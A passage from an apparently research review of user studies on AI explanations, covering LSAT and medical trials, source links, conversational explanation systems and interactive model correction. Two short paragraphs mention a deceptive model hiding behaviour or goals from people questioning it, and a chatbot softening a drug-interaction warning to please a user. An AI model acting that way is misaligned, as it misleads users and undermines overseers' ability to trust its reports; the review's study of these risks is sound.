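The AI's explanations helped people accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones. Students who saw them were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

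Cohen and colleagues also tested 100 students on visual puzzles, in which a person works out the pattern in a grid of shapes and picks the missing piece. Students working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Groups that saw an AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding a written explanation, a heat map or probabilities made no significant difference. On puzzles that the AI got wrong, students who saw a written explanation solved 16.2%, the lowest figure of any group with AI help, though the difference could be due to chance.

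In a smaller study, 27 students saw the AI's answer to a puzzle first and its explanation afterwards. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence barely changed after the answer, then rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

Differences in what readers could check may explain these conflicting results. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. An explanation for a wrong option must include a misreading or a bad inference, which a careful reader can look for by comparing each step with the text. The puzzles also contain everything needed, but readers have to turn the explanation's words back into shapes before they can compare it with the puzzle. On the engineering exam, a false step may look the same as a true one to someone who has not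 learned the physics. In the predictions about income and exams, two students with identical records can get different results. The facts given therefore could not determine the answer, and an explanation could only restate them more forcefully.

This fits the view that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check, but ease of checking does not explain all the results. Students could check the experts' explanations of LSAT questions just as they could the AI's, yet students given the experts' explanations did much worse. They rated those explanations as less clear, so the writing probably matters too. The tasks also differed in which AI model produced the answers and in how good its explanations were, and Cohen and colleagues say their experiments cannot separate these causes.

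*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. Some had no AI help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or its five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

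However, they also received better advice, because GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of the patients correctly when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers looked only at patients for whom GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. That analysis left out the patients for whom the format might have mattered most, so it does not rule out a benefit.

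Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with a list of five possible diagnoses. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of the time with the diagnosis alone. With the list, they chose its wrong first item between 63% and 80% of the time. The researchers suggest that people who see five named options are less likely to think of a sixth. The list gave a reason for each diagnosis but no argument against the first one, so it was not a two-sided explanation.

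### Evidence and sources beside the answer

When an explanation doesn't give readers enough to check, a designer can add material from outside the model, such as links to sources. Kim and colleagues tested such links with 308 people. Each question had two possible answers, such as yes or no, and was deliberately hard, with fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answering it correctly. Every participant saw both right and wrong answers from an invented chatbot, with and without explanations and sources.

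| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, while sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. If right and wrong answers are equally common, people's accuracy is 44.5% with the answer alone, 47.7% with an explanation, 52.6% with sources and 51.5% with both. Adding an explanation removed much of the protection that sources gave against wrong answers. A chatbot that provides both explanations and sources, as many do, may be less safe than one that gives a short answer and some links.

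Participants also rated how actionable each response was. For wrong answers without sources, adding an explanation raised the average rating from 2.91 to 5.32 out of 7. This was slightly higher than the 5.14 average for right answers with an explanation.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. These explanations contained what readers needed to find the mistake, but people still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation did not contradict itself.

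Sources also help only if people read them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Participants were right 60.1% of the time when they clicked and 49.2% when they did not, although those who click may be more careful anyway. The sources were real and mostly accurate. Worse ones could have lowered accuracy, since several participants wrote that links made an answer seem more credible.

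In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach. Their 208 participants checked eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and showed how certain it was. Participants could open two documents it had used with one click on the same page. One group also saw a justification of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third saw no explanation. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

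Participants valued the documents most. They reported using them in 67.8% of decisions and the explanations in 51.8%. The 51.8% includes a group that saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and its certainty instead of a real explanation. In the other two groups, the figure was about 60%. An explanation can save people effort by making them think they have read enough. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none, but the share who opened everything was 83% in the group without a real explanation, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two.

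Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Warren and colleagues argue that access to evidence lets people judge an AI's output whichever explanation they see. This is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped. Participants could also reject a verdict just by asking for more research, which is easier than finding the right answer. In daily life, someone using a chatbot to meet a deadline may not have that option.

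Evidence can mislead people too. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the documents' sources, and participants tried to guess how reliable each document was from clues such as whether it contained statistics. Numbers made a document more convincing even though participants didn't know where the numbers came from.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a study of 46 doctors working in dermatology, found that expert knowledge does not remove this risk. The doctors answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, then gave their final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Their relative AI reliance was 64.3% and their relative self-reliance was 64.6%, so they could tell good advice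 from bad to some extent.

The results changed when a doctor thought that at least one passage supported the AI.

| | No passage seemed to support the AI | A passage seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor was wrong, AI was right: doctor switched | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Doctor was right, AI was wrong: doctor kept their answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Doctors had good reason to pay attention to the passages. The AI was right about 92.9% of the questions for which most doctors saw support and 65.8% of the others. But when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. These numbers are small, and the passages may not have caused all of the switches. Doctors already persuaded by an answer may have been more willing to see support for it. A hospital could reduce the risk by checking whether the passages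 its system cites actually support the answers.

A person who is unsure about an answer can also ask the chatbot a follow-up question, but explanations make people less likely to do so. When Kim and colleagues showed participants wrong answers without sources, they said they would ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time if there was no explanation and 27.6% if there was one.

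## Explanation as a conversation

A refused applicant cannot ask a letter what it means, and a doctor cannot ask a heat map why it highlights the edge of a lung. Many researchers think that explanations would help more if people could question them. Their argument goes like this:

1. People who need an explanation differ in what they already know and what they want to do.
2. Someone who writes an explanation in advance cannot know all this about a particular reader.
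3. The reader's questions and misunderstandings reveal it.
4. An explanation fixed in advance will therefore often miss what the reader needs, and one that can respond will miss it less often.

People need different explanations. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) compares an explainer to a physics teacher, who explains things differently to students who know calculus and students who don't. According to *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026), one person's needs also change from one turn of a conversation to the next. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who regularly used explanation software. Twenty-four of the 26 disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation, and 24 raised the idea of a dialogue before the interviewers did. These people knew such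 software far better than most non-specialists do, and they were describing what they would like rather than what had helped them.

An explainer cannot foresee every need, partly because people who ask "why" want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and Miller's review found that they often leave the alternative unsaid. Weld and Bansal imagine software that identifies a photo as an indigo bunting, a blue bird. Pointing to the colour explains why it did not choose a different bird, such as a chickadee. But someone who wonders why it did not label the photo as blue jeans needs to hear about the wings and beak. Similarly, an applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may be thinking of a neighbour who got a loan, or of their own successful application last year. A lender could try to answer both, but each answer may raise a new question.

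The claim that questions reveal misunderstandings is weaker, because people only ask about gaps they have noticed. In the interviews for *Explanation Navigator*, nine people without training in machine learning tried to get information from explanations that did not contain it, and they rarely realised it was missing. Seven of them assumed that the features in a counterfactual explanation had mattered most to the original decision, although such an explanation lists only changes that would lead to a different decision. Someone who believes this has no reason to ask about it. But the interviewees were explaining their reasoning aloud, so an attentive listener could have heard the mistake. A conversation can therefore reveal a misunderstanding the reader hasn't noticed, as long as the explainer is looking for it.

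Even if all of this is right, a conversation may not be the best remedy. A lender could instead write a longer letter that answers the twenty most likely questions. Only experiments can show which works better.

### How people explain things to each other

Miller's review divides explaining into two processes, which Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) summarise in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. In the cognitive process, someone works out the causes of an event and selects a few of them. In the social process, they pass this knowledge to another person, usually by talking, until that person has enough information to understand. Methods such as SHAP are attempts at something like the cognitive process, without the social one.

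Madumal and colleagues wanted to know how the social process runs. They analysed 398 explanations in transcripts of journalists' interviews, chatbot conversations, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and Supreme Court hearings, and found a common pattern:

1. One person asks a question, or the explainer begins without being asked.
2. The explainer answers, or first asks what the question means.
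3. The listener acknowledges the explanation, asks a follow-up question or disputes what the explainer said.
4. A dispute starts an argument within the explanation. Either side can concede, object or explain further, and the conversation then returns to the explanation.
5. The conversation usually ends with an explanation or an acknowledgement. A question on a new topic starts another one.

An earlier model by the philosopher Douglas Walton had a separate stage for testing whether the listener had understood. Madumal and colleagues found no such stage in their transcripts, where listeners simply indicated that they had understood. Software that copied ordinary conversation would also lack this test, which is a fault because people often think they have understood an explanation when they haven't.

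The researchers tested their model with 14 people who played *Ticket to Ride*, a game about building railways. An assistant predicted the opponent's next routes, partly from the opponent's eye movements, and players could question it by text. A hidden person wrote the assistant's messages. Of the 101 conversations, 96 followed the pattern, but the hidden person had instructions to follow it, so only the players could depart from it. The study did not measure whether the conversations helped anyone understand the predictions or win.

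In Madumal and colleagues' model, the explainer knows something and passes it on. Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues argued in 2021 that the explainer and listener build the explanation together. *Bridging the Dual Nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this view as one in which the explainer keeps checking what the listener has understood and adjusts their support, while the listener's interests help decide what the explanation covers. Suppose a lender tells an applicant under 60 that it refused the loan because of low savings, and the applicant replies that they deposited $65,000 last week. The lender didn't have that fact, and the applicant now needs to know how to update their record rather than how much to save.

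Research on teaching offers some evidence that adapting an explanation to the listener works. Terfloth and colleagues cite studies in which learners did better with explanations fitted to their current understanding, and in which tutors communicated more effectively when they had accurate information about what learners already knew. Good human tutors may be hard to imitate, though. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which explanations adapted by a machine did not consistently work better than fixed ones.

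### A model that keeps track of the user

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that language models should behave more like tutors. They define agentic interpretability as a conversation over several turns in which a model actively helps someone understand it, using its picture of what that person knows. The person gradually forms a better picture of the model too. They contrast this with "inspective" interpretability, in which researchers examine a model's internals without its help.

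In this kind of conversation, the model might not only answer questions but also offer a clarification nobody requested, suggest something worth exploring, or change its approach when the user seems confused. To do this, it needs some information about the user. Otherwise it has to guess what they need or explain everything at length, and the user has to keep reminding it, for example, that they have never studied string theory. This information can be as simple as what the user said earlier in the conversation, or it can be an organised record of what they have and haven't understood.

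Kim and colleagues offer this as a proposal, and their examples are hypothetical. In one, a chess program infers that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then sets puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone. They also acknowledge that what a model infers about its user may affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. For example, a chatbot might tone down a warning about taking two medicines together if it infers that the user hopes to hear they are safe.

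### From a question to an answer

Weld and Bansal list seven things people should be able to do after a first explanation. The table applies six of them to a refused loan and leaves out the seventh, correcting the model itself.

| Follow-up | What the applicant might ask | What the software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Change the comparison | Why did you approve me last year? | Compare the two applications |
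| Ask for more detail | How does the model treat people over 60? | Describe its behaviour for that group |
| Ask for the grounds | What makes you think I won't repay? | Show the past borrowers who most influenced the decision |
| Ask how sensitive the decision is | How close was I? | Find the smallest change that leads to approval |
| Change the vocabulary | Can you explain this in terms of my monthly budget? | Rebuild the explanation from other features |
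| Change the input | That missed payment wasn't mine. What if you remove it? | Remove it and run the model again |

A system called TalkToModel can already answer many questions like these. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. It explains models that work with tables of data, and it handles each question in four steps:

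1. The user types a question in ordinary words.
2. A language model translates it into a request in a small programming language. The language has operations for selecting a group of people, changing a feature, getting a prediction, ranking features, finding counterfactuals and so on.
3. Ordinary software carries out the request on the model and the data.
4. The system puts the results into sentences written in advance and shows them to the user, who can ask another question.

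The system turns a question about what would happen to patients over 30 if their body mass index rose by 10 into three operations: select the patients over 30, add 10 to their index, and run the model. If the user asks about "these people", the system searches the conversation for the last group it selected. When someone asks for the most important features, the system runs several versions of LIME and SHAP. It then alters the features that each version ranks highest, and uses the version whose top features affect the prediction most.

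Suppose the imaginary lender installs a similar system, and the applicant who is over 60 and has low savings starts by asking, "Why did you refuse me?" The system translates this into a request for each feature's importance. The software calculates Shapley values of −1/2 for age and −1/2 for savings, and the system replies, "Compared with an approved applicant who is under 60 and has high savings, your age and savings counted equally against you."

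The applicant makes the natural mistake and asks, "So I'll get the loan once I've saved $60,000?" The system treats this as a request to run the model on the same application with savings of $60,000, then answers, "No. With savings of $60,000, the model would still refuse you." The applicant asks what else they could change. The system searches for a counterfactual that leaves age as it is, finds none, and replies, "Nothing you can change would lead this model to approve you."

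Finally, the applicant asks, "What if I were 50?" They don't mention savings, so the system keeps the $60,000 from the earlier question and replies, "If you were 50 and had $60,000 in savings, the model would approve you."

In the earlier example, an applicant who received the same Shapley values in a letter saved up for a loan they could never get. Here, asking one question revealed the misreading, and running the model once corrected it. The applicant can now try another lender or complain of age discrimination. A good letter could have told them this, but only if the lender had foreseen their questions, and an applicant under 60 would have needed a different letter.

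The translation step can go wrong. Slack and colleagues tested it on questions about credit, diabetes and reoffending, and the best version translated 64% to 77% of them exactly right. When a question needed a combination of operations absent from the training examples, accuracy was 24% to 51%. Current language models would probably do much better, but any mistranslation produces a correct answer to a question the user didn't ask. The prewritten sentences offer some protection because they restate the group and the change. The applicant who asked about being 50 could see that the answer assumed savings of $60,000.

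### Whether talking improves understanding

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard in which users click through tabs and charts to find explanations. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no experience of machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each participant used one system to answer five questions about a diabetes model and the other to answer five similar questions.

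| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: answers that were correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine learning group: answers that were correct | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 158.8 seconds | 76.3 seconds |

The healthcare workers got about 49% of the questions right with the dashboard and 79% with TalkToModel, if unanswered questions count as failures. The questions asked for facts about the model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that required them to find the right tab, select the right patient and rank the features. The trial shows that asking questions is a good way to look up such facts, but it did not test whether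 the answers helped anyone judge the model's predictions or treat patients better.

Mindlin and colleagues came closer to testing a conversation against a longer letter. Their 200 non-specialist participants learned about a model that predicted people's incomes. One group received a written report with all the available explanations. The other could get the same explanations in a chat window by choosing questions from a list. Both groups then guessed the model's predictions for other people, and the chat group was significantly more accurate. Since both groups had access to the same explanations, the improvement came from how people received them. The chat group did not have to think of questions, and the system did not adapt to them. Letting people choose what to read next, in small pieces, may provide much of the benefit of a conversation.

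Free-form conversation can help too, at least with a good explainer. In an experiment in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), people saw explanations from three image-recognition networks and had to choose the one that would be most accurate on new images. The networks gave identical predictions for different reasons, so participants could only choose well by understanding the explanations. Participants then discussed the explanations with what they believed was an automated system, though human experts wrote the replies. The conversations improved their choices, understanding and trust.

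Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, replaced the experts with a language model that can also read images. They trained it on conversations it had generated, after removing replies that a second model classified as false. Sixty people without AI expertise took part in three equal groups. Those who talked to the trained model improved more in understanding, trust and choice of network than those who talked to the untrained version or read about the explanations alone. The filter was right only 79.5% of the time in tests, so the training conversations probably still contained errors.

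What an explainer says also matters. In a study by Terfloth and colleagues, trained explainers described the board game *Quarto!* to 104 students who had never played it. Some explainers focused on the pieces and rules, some on strategy and what makes the game interesting, and some connected the two. Students who heard the connected version applied what they had learned better than students in the other two groups taken together, but they didn't know the facts of the game any better. The effect was small, accounting for about 4.5% of the variation in scores. For a loan applicant, the equivalent would be linking how the model uses savings to what the applicant is trying to achieve.

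### People who do not know what to ask

Conversation requires users to work out what they are missing. The interviews for *Explanation Navigator* show how hard this can be. Participants studied three explanations separately, then saw them together on a dashboard that contained everything they needed to correct their mistakes. Many stuck with the explanation they found most intuitive, treated the others as confirmation when they seemed to agree with it, and ignored them when they didn't.

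An ordinary chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not solve the problem either. One participant believed that the steepness of a curve showed how important a feature was, when it actually showed how the score would change if that feature changed. The chatbot gave this person the correct importance scores but didn't explain what was wrong with their reasoning, and they still preferred to use the curve.

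The researchers therefore built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot tells the user why not, then provides an explanation that can. In a trial, 316 people saw either importance scores or curves for two applicants. One group had only the explanation and a short note about it. A second group also used a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third used the full chatbot. Everyone then answered questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the ten questions, the correct response was that the explanation could not provide the answer.

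| Unanswerable questions that people recognised | Explanation only | Chat that states its limits | Chat that also supplies what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance scores | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

With importance scores, participants' accuracy on questions that the explanation could answer also rose, from 67.6% without a chatbot to 80.4% with the full version, so they had not simply learned to say "cannot tell" more often. However, people who used a chatbot spent about five or six minutes longer on the study, and some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention. The trial did not test an ordinary chatbot, so the evidence that the full version is better comes from the nine interviews.

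In 77.5% of the questions they typed, participants asked for something that the explanation on the screen did not contain. This supports the claim that a single explanation leaves most questions unanswered, although participants had to ask at least five questions about each applicant and might have asked fewer by choice. A system can also offer a list of questions, as Mindlin and colleagues' did, or volunteer information, as Kim and colleagues propose. The applicant who is over 60 should not have to ask whether saving would help, because the lender's system could check and tell them at the start.

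### Persuasion

A more serious worry is that a conversational system will convince people when it is wrong. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people, who judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then could change their answers after seeing the predictions of a model that was right 70% of the time.

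One group got no explanation, and another got a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores and counterfactuals. Three groups got the same kinds of explanation through a chat. In the basic chat, people chose questions from menus. A guided version also directed them to the features they had given as reasons for their first decision, an idea taken from evaluative AI. In the last version, people could type anything, and an agent built on the language model GPT-4 ran the explanation software and described the results.

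| | No explanation | Dashboard | Basic chat | Guided chat | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Rightly switched to the model's answer | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Rightly kept their own answer | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average time in the study | 22 minutes | 34 minutes | 52 minutes | 45 minutes | 62 minutes |

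People given any kind of explanation agreed with the model more, and were much less likely to keep their own answer when it was right and the model was wrong. Their final decisions were not significantly more accurate. Every group would have done better by accepting all of the model's predictions, 70% of which were correct.

Most of this harm occurred even without conversation. The share of right answers that people kept fell from 57% to 29% with the dashboard alone. The two chats with menus were not significantly worse than the dashboard, but the language-model agent was, at 11%. He and colleagues added the agent as a follow-up after registering their hypotheses, so this comparison was not planned. Each person also had few chances to keep a right answer, since the model was wrong about only three of the ten applicants. Still, the drop was much larger when a language model presented the results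 of the same tools in fluent prose.

He and colleagues found no significant difference in their planned test of whether chat gave people a better understanding of the model than the dashboard did. They state in their results that they found no support for that hypothesis, but they report in their abstract that chat did give a better understanding. People with the agent did significantly worse than those with the dashboard or the other chats on one measure, which compared the three features participants gave as reasons for their decision with the features that mattered most to the model. This measure is a poor test of understanding, because someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would get a low score.

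He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people who have explored a system think they understand it better than they do. This fits their finding that people who felt they understood the model better also tended to overrely on it more. They suggest that a chat should be only as convincing as the advice is reliable, and should help people find the model's weaknesses as well as its strengths. Similarly, 24 of the 26 doctors and policy researchers Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed wanted a system to tell them how accurate its explanations were.

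Conversation sometimes makes people less discerning, but in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* it helped them choose between networks that looked equally good. The explanations in that experiment contained the information people needed to choose, whereas a loan applicant's details can't show whether the applicant will repay. It may also matter that participants were comparing three systems, so the conversation gave them no single answer to defer to.

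*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) notes that no earlier work had directly tested whether chatting with a language model about a model's explanations helps people spot that model's errors, and proposes an experiment to test this. The agent group in the study by He and colleagues comes close to such a test, and its result is discouraging. A doctor deciding whether to follow a risk score does not yet have a good reason to prefer a chatbot to a well-designed display.

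### Dependence on an honest explainer

A conversation with a model is only useful if its answers are true. Kim and colleagues accept that agentic interpretability relies on a cooperative model, and that a deceptive one could hide important behaviour from the person questioning it. For high-stakes uses, such as checking a model for hidden goals, they think inspective methods may be more suitable. They also suggest combining the two approaches by altering a model's internal workings while asking it to explain what has changed, much as surgeons talk to patients during some brain operations. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with evidence the researchers could see. A non-specialist, such as a person asking a chatbot about two medicines, has no way to do this.

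TalkToModel avoids part of the problem by using its language model only to translate questions. Other software calculates the answers, and the system reports them in prewritten sentences, so it cannot invent a reason as a chatbot explaining its own answer can. Its answers can still mislead people if the underlying method does, as the Shapley values misled the applicant at first. The agent described by He and colleagues also got its explanations from separate software, so accurate calculations do not prevent overreliance when a language model writes them up in its own words.

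The user also depends on whoever runs the system. A lender decides which requests its software will carry out, and could refuse to run the model with a different age. The applicant would then never learn that the model would approve a 50-year-old with savings of $60,000 but would still refuse them with the same savings. Such an omission might be harder to notice in a chat that answers most questions than in a short letter. A regulator could specify which questions a lender's system has to answer.

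### Time and records

Whether a chat is faster than a dashboard depends on the task. In TalkToModel's trial, healthcare workers and machine learning specialists had specific questions to answer, and they answered them about twice as fast with TalkToModel as with a dashboard. In He and colleagues' experiment, participants had to explore at least two explanations for each decision, and they took much longer with a chat than with a dashboard. Compared with having no explanation, the basic chat added 30 minutes over ten decisions, or about three minutes each, including time spent learning to use it. That may be too long for a doctor with a full waiting room to spend on every risk score, but a loan applicant about to spend years saving can easily spare an hour.

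Conversations are also hard to repeat. Two applicants with identical details may ask different questions and get different explanations, so an inspector can't compare the lender's explanations as easily as if they were letters. Kim and colleagues point out that controlled comparisons are also difficult in research, because the user's replies become part of the method. They suggest using language models to play the user where appropriate, while still measuring whether real people do better at their tasks.

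*Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (Kalo, Guha and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that explains AI outputs in conversation. It bases its explanations on provenance, a record of the data and steps that produced an output. Six simulated users, including a "curious citizen" and a "data skeptic", each questioned it for three turns, and another language model graded the conversations. Average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 4.2 to 5.0 for correctness and from 3.2 to 4.0 for engagement. The test can help developers compare versions of the chatbot, but it cannot show that the chatbot helps anyone understand an output, because no real people took part.

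To supply the missing record, Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a report at the end of the conversation, like the minutes of a meeting, which the user can check and correct. But a language model's summary may omit things. A system like TalkToModel could keep a more reliable record by saving each translated request with its result. An inspector could then rerun the applicant's four requests on the same model to check each answer, or run them for a thousand other applicants to see whether age changes the decision.

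An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs something in writing, so a lender could send a letter first and offer a conversation to people who have more questions. The letter would give every applicant the same minimum explanation, including those who would never think to ask.

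## Explanation in which the user corrects the model

The applicant who questioned the lender's chat system learned a good deal about the model but did not change it. In a stronger kind of exchange, the user's reply changes the model or the user's own work, such as a draft, and the next explanation shows the effect. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, call a system correctable if a person can adapt it in a targeted way so that it makes correct decisions. The person can do this by relabelling data or constraining how the model learns.

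### One round of correction

Imagine a program that sorts email into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. It compares how often each word appears in the messages already in each folder. It has seen only a few messages, and by chance several of the hockey ones were about games on Tuesdays.

| Word | Uses per 1,000 words of hockey messages | Uses per 1,000 words of baseball messages |
|---|---|---|
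| "Tuesday" | 6 | 2 |
| "pitcher" | 2 | 4 |

A new message contains both words. "Tuesday" favours hockey by 3 to 1 and "pitcher" favours baseball by 2 to 1, so together they favour hockey by 3 to 2. If the folders are the same size, one round of correction goes like this:

1. The program puts the message in the hockey folder with 60% confidence and shows which folder each word favours.
2. The user knows that both sports have games on Tuesdays, so they delete "Tuesday" from the list of words the program uses.
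3. The program recalculates without that word. Only "pitcher" is left, and it favours baseball by 2 to 1.
4. The program moves the message to the baseball folder with about 67% confidence. Its new explanation lists only "pitcher".

The user can also give a word more weight. The program works out how common a word is with this formula:

**frequency of a word in a folder = (real uses + imaginary uses) ÷ (the same total for all words in the folder)**

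Every word starts with one imaginary use, so the program doesn't treat a word as impossible in a folder where it has never appeared. If the user adds eight imaginary uses of "pitcher" to the baseball folder, the word's frequency there rises from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 1,008. The word now favours baseball by about 6 to 1, and the program's confidence rises to about 86%. The correction works like new training data, but the user doesn't have to find new messages.

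### Explanatory debugging

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues tested a program of this kind, EluciDebug, in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015). *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes their approach, explanatory debugging, as the first to explicitly use explanations when people train a model interactively. The approach requires explanations to be true of the model and as complete as possible without overwhelming the user. Users must be able to correct an explanation directly, see even the small effects of a correction, and undo it. The program must never ignore a correction.

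The 77 participants had little or no programming experience. They had half an hour to improve a program that sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders. Each folder started with five messages, and another 1,185 were unsorted. Both groups could label messages by putting them in the right folder, but only one group could also see and correct the words the program used to sort them. The table gives accuracy as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the program puts messages in the wrong folder or misses ones that belong there.

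| | Labels and word corrections | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 score with the selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 score if the program learns from the labels alone and uses every word | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the program, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

In the program participants used, each action by the group that could correct words improved the F1 score about twice as much as each action by the labels-only group. But that program let the labels-only group use just ten words at a time. When the researchers recalculated the results using every word, the labels-only group's 182 labels produced the best sorter. Correcting reasons is therefore most useful when examples are scarce, such as when someone wants to sort messages about a new project and has only a few to start with.

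The difference in understanding is less impressive than it looks because the group that had used explanations had a list of the program's important words in front of them during the test, and most of their advantage came from spotting words with no obvious link to a topic. Few people in either group realised that the number of messages in each folder also affected the result, although EluciDebug's explanations showed this.

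### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Labels cannot fix a model that gets the right answer for a bad reason. If a model recognises a shoe in a photo only because of a grey patch in the corner, a user who can only label photos will confirm the answer. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposed explanatory interactive learning, which lets the user accept the answer but reject the reason.

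The method uses LIME to show which parts of the photo mattered, and the user marks the patch as irrelevant. The software then makes copies of the photo with the patch scrambled, labels each one "shoe" and adds them to the training data. The patch no longer helps identify these copies, so retraining pushes the model to use the shoe itself.

Teso and Kersting tested this on a collection of 70,000 images of clothes, shoes and bags. They added a patch to each image. In the training images, the patch's shade indicated the correct answer, but in the test images it was random. A neural network trained without corrections got 48% of the test images right. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised this to 82%, and more copies raised it above 85%. An older method, which uses the correction to train the network not to respond to the marked pixels, reached 85%.

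Software simulated the user and made these corrections, marking the patch perfectly in every training image. A real user would make mistakes and give up long before correcting tens of thousands of images.

Teso and Kersting also showed 17 students three recordings of a model learning to classify tiny images. The model made the same predictions in all three. Six students thought it had learned the correct rule when they saw no explanations, eleven when the explanations eventually highlighted the right pixels, and two when the explanations never did. The explanations helped students notice when the model gave right answers for a bad reason, but the students did not correct the model.

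### Healthcare workers and a diabetes model

More recent studies have asked medical staff to improve a model by correcting its training data. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked 70 people who had cared for diabetes patients to make a diabetes model more accurate within 15 minutes. Participants could remove a feature, limit its range or let the software fix problems such as extreme values. After each change, the software retrained the model and updated its accuracy and explanations.

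One group saw explanations of the model, such as importance scores. Another saw explanations of the training data, such as how each measurement varied between patients. A third group saw both kinds, and 16 of its 18 members improved the model. The third group's models were significantly more accurate than those of the other groups. Its members found the task more demanding, but their trust and understanding did not differ significantly from those of the other groups.

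The researchers also interviewed 30 other healthcare workers. Sixteen said that explanations of the model alone were not enough and did not help them act. One noticed that accuracy had risen after a change but did not understand why.

*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) reports a follow-up study in which 74 healthcare workers saw both kinds of explanation. Half edited the data themselves, and 84% of them improved the model. The other half could only choose which of the software's automatic fixes to apply, and 67% of them improved it. Editing by hand took more clicks, but the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

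These percentages probably make the participants look more skilful than they were. People could retrain the model several times, and in the 2024 study they kept the version with the highest accuracy shown on the screen. If a random change had an even chance of raising that figure, someone who tried three changes would have a seven in eight chance of beating the original model. The differences between groups are better evidence, because every group could benefit from this kind of luck. A stricter test would run the chosen models on new patients.

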